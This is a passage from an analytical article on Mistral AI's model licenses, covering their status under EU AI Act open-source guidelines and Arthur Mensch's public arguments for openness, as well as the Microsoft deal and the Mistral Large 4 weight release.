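| Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Separate commercial licenses for specific uses disqualify a license | Almost certainly fails |

The modified MIT license is the hardest to classify. The guidelines reject restrictions triggered by "user scale thresholds", such as a limit on monthly active users. Mistral's limit is based on the revenue of the company using the model, but it probably still violates the guidelines, since they allow no restrictions on use beyond attribution, sharing terms and safety. They also treat dual licensing, where some users get a model free and others must pay, as a form of monetization. Mistral's paid service for its Apache 2.0 models is not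 a problem, because nobody has to buy it to use the weights.

Mistral Large 3's license qualifies for the exemption, but it is unclear whether the model counts as a systemic risk. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per active parameter for each token. With 41 billion active parameters, Large 3 would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations at roughly 41 trillion tokens, which is a lot but not implausible for a model of its generation. Because Mistral hasn't disclosed how much training data it used, outsiders can't do this calculation to determine whether the exemption applies.

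Because of the exemption, a business could learn more about the training of Large 4 than about that of Large 3, even though Large 4 has the more restrictive license. Unless exempt, a provider must give companies that build on its model documentation covering the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it. Mistral must provide this information for Large 4 if that model does not qualify as open source, but not for Large 3 if that model qualifies and falls below the systemic-risk line.

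Mistral must publish a summary of its training content whether or not its models count as open source. The Commission explains that open-source models are not exempt from this duty because an open license does not necessarily reveal much about the data. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, but Large 3 and Large 4 came later and get no delay. In April 2026, the European index recorded no information about Large 3's data. Its researchers may have missed a summary that Mistral published elsewhere, but if there was none, Mistral was in breach.

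The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on August 24.

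## How Mensch describes and defends openness

Arthur Mensch usually calls Mistral's downloadable models "open source", though he sometimes says "open-weight". He has defended releasing them since the company's first year. Some of his arguments hold for any model with downloadable weights, but others also require a permissive license or information about training, which Mistral doesn't always provide.

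### His use of the two terms

In 2024 Mensch usually used the term "open source". In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, he told the investor Elad Gil, "Our purpose is to release the best open source models." The term was accurate for the licenses of Mistral 7B and Mixtral, which were under Apache 2.0. He also told Gil that Mistral shipped the weights of its closed models to some customers, who could fine-tune them "the same way they would do it with open source models". So he didn't think sharing a model's weights was enough to make it open source.

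On February 28, 2024, Mensch wrote on X that Mistral was "still committed to leading open-weight models", The Hindu reported. By May he was using the term "open source" again, in an interview with TIME. He seems to have meant the same models both times.

The company was more careful that month in describing Codestral, its first model under the non-production license (MNPL). In *Codestral*, Willison called the license "extremely restrictive" but credited Mistral with consistently writing "open-weights" rather than "open source" in its marketing.

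In March 2025 Mensch was promoting a renewed focus on open source, partly to compete with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. "It's as open as you can be," he said of Mistral's approach (Goldman, 2025, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*). He listed the weights, the inference code and "a lot of findings", and acknowledged that Mistral kept some trade secrets. Some developers are more open, since they also publish their training code and data. Mistral also had a billboard in Silicon Valley saying that most of its models were "actually" open, an implied criticism of Meta's more restrictive license. The exceptions included Mistral Large, which was still limited to non-commercial research, while Meta let all but the very largest companies use Llama commercially.

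In June 2026 Mensch promised that Mistral's coming models would be open-weight. Weeks later he published a LinkedIn post urging companies to abandon closed models. Its link, which LinkedIn generates from a post's first words, reads "of course you need to use open source models". *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) also describes the post as a call for open-source models. But the company's newest general-purpose model at the time, Mistral Medium 3.5, had a revenue cap and was only open-weight. Mensch and Mistral tend to distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source" when they announce or promise particular models with restrictions, but mix the terms when they argue for openness in general.

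### Customers' control over their data and systems

Mensch's main argument is that companies that have a model's weights depend less on their supplier. At an event hosted by the investment firm Sequoia in spring 2024, recorded in *Open sourcing the AI ecosystem ft. Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI*, he said developers could run such a model anywhere and modify it until it performed nearly as well as the largest models at much lower cost. He told TIME that Mistral gives some customers the software and "then we disappear from the loop", which leaves those customers in control of their data.

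Mensch made the same case more sharply in the July 2026 post. He wrote that closed providers were forcing customers to let them retain data and gaining "immense leverage" over their businesses. He added that some labs used this information to go after their most successful customers. Stan points out that Mensch offered no evidence for this last charge. Mensch also advised companies to keep their data in open systems and train their own models. Mistral sells products to help with this.

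The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* accused him of "arguing his own book" but cited an experiment that partly supports him. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the startup Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, on the fund's own investor evaluations. The fine-tuned model reached 84.7% accuracy on financial documents, against 78.2% for the best frontier model, and cost nearly 14 times less to run. Both companies had an interest in the result, and closed labs could buy similar data. Still, the experiment is the kind of project Mensch recommends. Because of the revenue cap, Bridgewater would almost certainly have had to pay Mistral to do the same with Medium 3.5.

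That cap excluded most of the large companies Mensch addressed in July. They could use the older Mistral Large 3 freely under Apache 2.0, or buy a license for the newer model. Mistral Large 4, released in October, has a license that allows most of them to use it.

In its announcement of the Large 4 weights, Mistral also promised customers the power to "own" their AI. In *Who Controls AI?* (2026), the transcript of a July panel, Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, says that open source lets countries own technology instead of renting it. A profile of Mensch published with the transcript attributes the remark to Mensch. Mensch compared AI with energy and warned that a country becomes dependent if it buys too much of its AI from abroad.

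None of Mistral's licenses makes the user an owner. Apache 2.0 comes closest, since its copyright license is irrevocable. Mistral can end the research license (MRL) after a breach, and a company can outgrow the revenue cap. If Cornelißen reads the Large 4 license correctly, a bank that bought a small hosting company would need Mistral's permission to keep using the model in its own business. These users have more control than customers who only have API access, but for some of them that control depends on conditions Mistral wrote.

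### Inspection and audit

Mensch also argues that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine it. He told Gil that Mistral had spoken up during "a big movement against open source AI" in October 2023, and that open source was the right way to make the technology "secure and well evaluated". He told TIME that open source was the only way people had found to govern software collectively, and gave operating systems and cybersecurity as examples.

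The comparison with operating systems is imperfect. A programmer can read an operating system's source code and find the line that causes a fault, but researchers can't read a model's weights to find out how the developer trained it. Having the weights still has advantages over using an API, because researchers can run the model as often as they like, study its internal activity and be sure that nobody has changed it between tests.

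Mensch made a similar point at the Sequoia event when someone asked what Mistral learned from rivals' models such as Grok. "You can't learn a lot of things from weights," he said. When another person asked whether he would share how Mistral collects its data and trains its models, he said the company would go no further than releasing weights, to avoid giving competitors its "recipe." He added that it could disclose more if everyone else did. He told TIME that he would love to allow more transparency about training data, but that the way Mistral selects and treats data was a large part of its intellectual property.

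That position is understandable for a small company. It also means outsiders can audit how a Mistral model behaves but not how Mistral trained it.

Some licenses restrict even the first kind of audit. The MRL bars a security firm from testing Mistral Large 2 for a paying client, because that is commercial work. A large accounting firm needs a separate license to examine Devstral 2 because its revenue is over the limit, but both firms could examine Large 4.

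### Competition with a few large suppliers

Mistral told investors in 2023 that "an oligopoly is shaping up" and that all its major members were American, according to a leaked pitch deck quoted in Sifted's *Mistral's deal with Microsoft is causing controversy* (2024). At Sequoia, Mensch talked about research instead. He said AI had advanced because laboratories built on one another's published work, that this largely stopped in 2022, and that the founders wanted to correct the field's direction. He said he did not mind competition from other open developers, since everyone should benefit from having several of them.

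Apache 2.0 fits this argument well. Any hosting company can sell access to Mistral Large 3, so customers can compare prices and change hosts without changing models. Mistral Large 4 fits the argument much less well because its license restricts hosting. Cornelißen observes that this restriction mainly affects hosts and cloud companies, including European ones that sell open models as a service. Microsoft and Nvidia already offer Large 4, but a small French host needs Mistral's permission to compete with them.

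The restriction may still help Mistral survive as a competitor to the American labs, which has some value for European customers. But it does this by limiting competition among the companies that sell Mistral's model.

### The claim that open models carry no risk

"I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," Mensch told TIME in May 2024. "I only see benefits." Asked whether he could imagine a model that Mistral should not release, he replied, "Not in the foreseeable future," arguing that its models had predictable capabilities. He compared them with the C programming language, which nobody has banned even though people can write malware in it. In his view, regulators should control the quality of applications and leave the underlying technology alone.

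The analogy is flawed because a programmer who writes malware in C still has to find a weakness and work out how to exploit it, and models increasingly do that part. In its October 2026 preview of Large 4, Mistral reported that the model scored 82% on a test of reproducing real software vulnerabilities and then patching them, the highest score of any model.

Mistral now acts as if there is some risk. Before releasing the Large 4 weights, it had security companies and state authorities red-team the model, or probe it for dangerous behavior. Cornelißen reports that Mistral then warned that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that it planned to strengthen its safeguards over the following months. People who run their own copies will get those improvements only if they install new versions.

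A good argument for releasing the model anyway is that the benefits exceed the risks, which is easier to defend than Mensch's claim that there are no risks. Defenders often have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it, but Mistral noted that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on the same test because they refused to do it. A company responding to an attack also needs a model it won't lose access to halfway through. The license does nothing to reduce the risks, since its main restriction concerns who sells hosted access.

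### The commercial case for restrictions

Mistral has to pay for training, and its rivals have far more money. Mensch told TIME that the company had spent a little over €25 million in twelve months and was "of course not" profitable. His plan was for developers to build with the free models and then pay for better ones, or for help running them at scale.

When Mistral AI introduced the MNPL in May 2024, it said it was happy to see others build "high-margin products" with its models, but that this "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". It said the new license would ensure that people who built businesses on its work did so in a way that was fair to all sides. The company therefore planned two product families, only one of them under Apache 2.0. Mensch had described a similar split at Sequoia, between open source and commercial models, and warned that it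 "might evolve with time".

At Sequoia he also named MongoDB, a database company, as a good example of balancing free and paid products. In 2018 MongoDB had changed its license so that companies selling its database as a service had to publish the code of that service. Mistral's restriction on hosting Large 4 addresses the same worry, that a cloud company will earn money from a free product while its developer earns nothing.

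The reasoning is sound, but the early licenses fit it poorly. The MRL forbids a startup from building even a proof of concept, when it has no profits to share and might become a paying customer. The later restrictions fit the reasoning better, because the revenue cap applies to companies that can afford to pay and the hosting restriction applies to those that compete with Mistral's own service.

Mistral hasn't always explained this clearly to customers. In October 2026, the French site Le Recul found a pricing page on which Mistral described its open-weight models as Apache 2.0 for research and individual use, but added that "commercial deployments require a Mistral license". This is wrong for models under Apache 2.0, which already allows commercial use, and a company that believed it might pay for a license it didn't need.

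### The Microsoft deal

The argument over whether Mistral was retreating from openness began on February 26, 2024, when Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership with the company. The deal gave Mistral access to Microsoft's computing infrastructure and put its new flagship model, Mistral Large, on the Azure cloud service. The model was closed, and Maginative's *Mistral Announces Le Chat and Mistral Large* reports that Mensch confirmed to Le Monde that customers could get it only through commercial partnerships. The Hindu, citing the Financial Times, put Microsoft's investment at €15 million.

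Some of Mistral's admirers took this badly. "It is so over," wrote one Reddit user quoted by Sifted, and another wrote "GREED". Andreas Goeldi, an investor at b2venture, thought the company would probably not fully live up to its early ideals of openness. Yann Lechelle, a former chief executive of the French cloud company Scaleway, called the deal "one giant leap for Microsoft" because it reinforced the dominance of the big cloud companies.

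Mensch replied on X two days after the announcement. He called the speculation "creative interpretations" and said that Microsoft was a distribution partner that had invested in "a small convertible note", a loan that can turn into shares. He said open models were still coming but asked for patience because Mistral had little computing power, writing that "1.5k H100s only got us this far", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft and French AI startup Mistral announce collaboration* (2024).

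TIME later asked Mensch why Mistral's most capable models had moved behind an API. "This is not something that we changed on," he said, adding that the company had always meant to combine leading open models with paid premium features. As for dependence on Microsoft, he said Mistral used four cloud providers and was "cloud independent by design".

He was right that Mistral had announced a commercial offering from the start, alongside its first model in September 2023, so the closed flagship broke no promise. But in December 2023 users could download Mixtral and use it for anything, and two months later the company's best model was available only for a fee. Mensch acknowledged this to Gil, saying that the closed models were "much stronger actually at that point in time". Mistral released the weights of the next version, Mistral Large 2, later in 2024, but only for non-commercial research.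 Critics who had expected no more open models were wrong, though the best ones did come with conditions, as they had predicted, at least until Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

### The promise of June 2026

Mistral Large 4 was the first big test of Mensch's promise that coming models would be open-weight. For about three weeks, the promise looked unfulfilled. Mistral launched the model on October 6 only through its own service and planned to release the weights by the end of the month. In its changelog that day, Mistral already called Large 4 "an open-weight" model but added that open weights were "coming soon".

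Le Recul checked the documentation on October 9 and found "Coming soon" under both weights and license. Mistral's catalog named the licenses of its other open models but listed Large 4 only as "OPEN". Companies considering the model could not tell whether they would be allowed to run it commercially. Until the release, customers also had the same dependence on a provider that Mensch had warned them about in July.

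Mistral published the weights and the license on October 29, within its own deadline. The delay helped somewhat, because the released version had three more weeks of training than the preview. Stanciuc reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%.

Mensch has kept his promise of an open-weight flagship, because an open-weight model can have a license that restricts hosting. If he had promised an open-source model, he would have broken that promise by restricting hosting.

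It is less clear whether he has kept the promise for everything Mistral makes. The changelog lists new speech models after Large 4, and the entry for one of them, Voxtral Small Transcribe 3, doesn't mention downloadable weights. If Mensch meant every coming model, Mistral would have to release the weights of the speech models too.
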